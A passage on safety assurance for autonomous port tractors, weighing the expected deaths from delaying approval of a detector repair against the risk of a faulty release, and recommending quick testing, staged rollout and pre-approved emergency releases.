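Assessors can estimate the risk added by waiting for a repair to be approved. Suppose a fault makes the detector miss 3 workers in 1,000, and a repair would restore the approved rate of 1 in 1,000. The fleet runs 25,000 hours a month, so expected deaths are 0.0075 a month with the fault and 0.0025 without it. Waiting three months for approval therefore adds 0.015 expected deaths. But the repair might go wrong, and the table gives the probability of failure at which releasing it immediately is as dangerous as waiting.

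| How the repaired detector performs if the repair goes wrong | Expected deaths per month | Chance of this at which the two choices are equal |
|---|---|---|
| It misses 1 worker in 100 | 0.025 | 22% |
| It misses 1 worker in 20 | 0.125 | 4% |
| It misses everyone | 2.5 | 0.2% |

If the chance of a bad release is lower than the figure shown, immediate release is safer. The calculation assumes that a bad release would stay in service for as long as the approval would have taken. Monitoring should shorten that time, since even five tractors would provide enough data within a day or two to show that a detector was missing everyone. The most important steps are therefore a quick test that rules out a very bad release, followed by a small rollout and a rehearsed rollback. A full demonstration that the new detector meets its target can come later.

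The argument against delaying a release applies only when the release repairs a known fault. A release that makes the tractors faster or adds a function has no safety benefit to delay, so waiting for approval costs the port money but leaves workers no worse off. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Evaluating risks and benefits of RAS operation* says that approving an autonomous system often requires weighing the risks it introduces against those it removes, including the uncertainty in both. It does not yet give practical guidance on how to do this.

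Restricting operation often makes the choice easier. If the fault appears only on wet nights, the port can suspend work on those nights while the assessor examines the repair, so workers face neither the known fault nor an untested correction. When no restriction would help and the fault is serious, the regulator should allow an emergency release under conditions it approved beforehand, and require the full assessment afterwards. The port should then have to show that the release corrected a measured fault and made no other changes. Waymo, by contrast, released its urgent fix with other changes to behaviour around school buses, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell what each change achieved.
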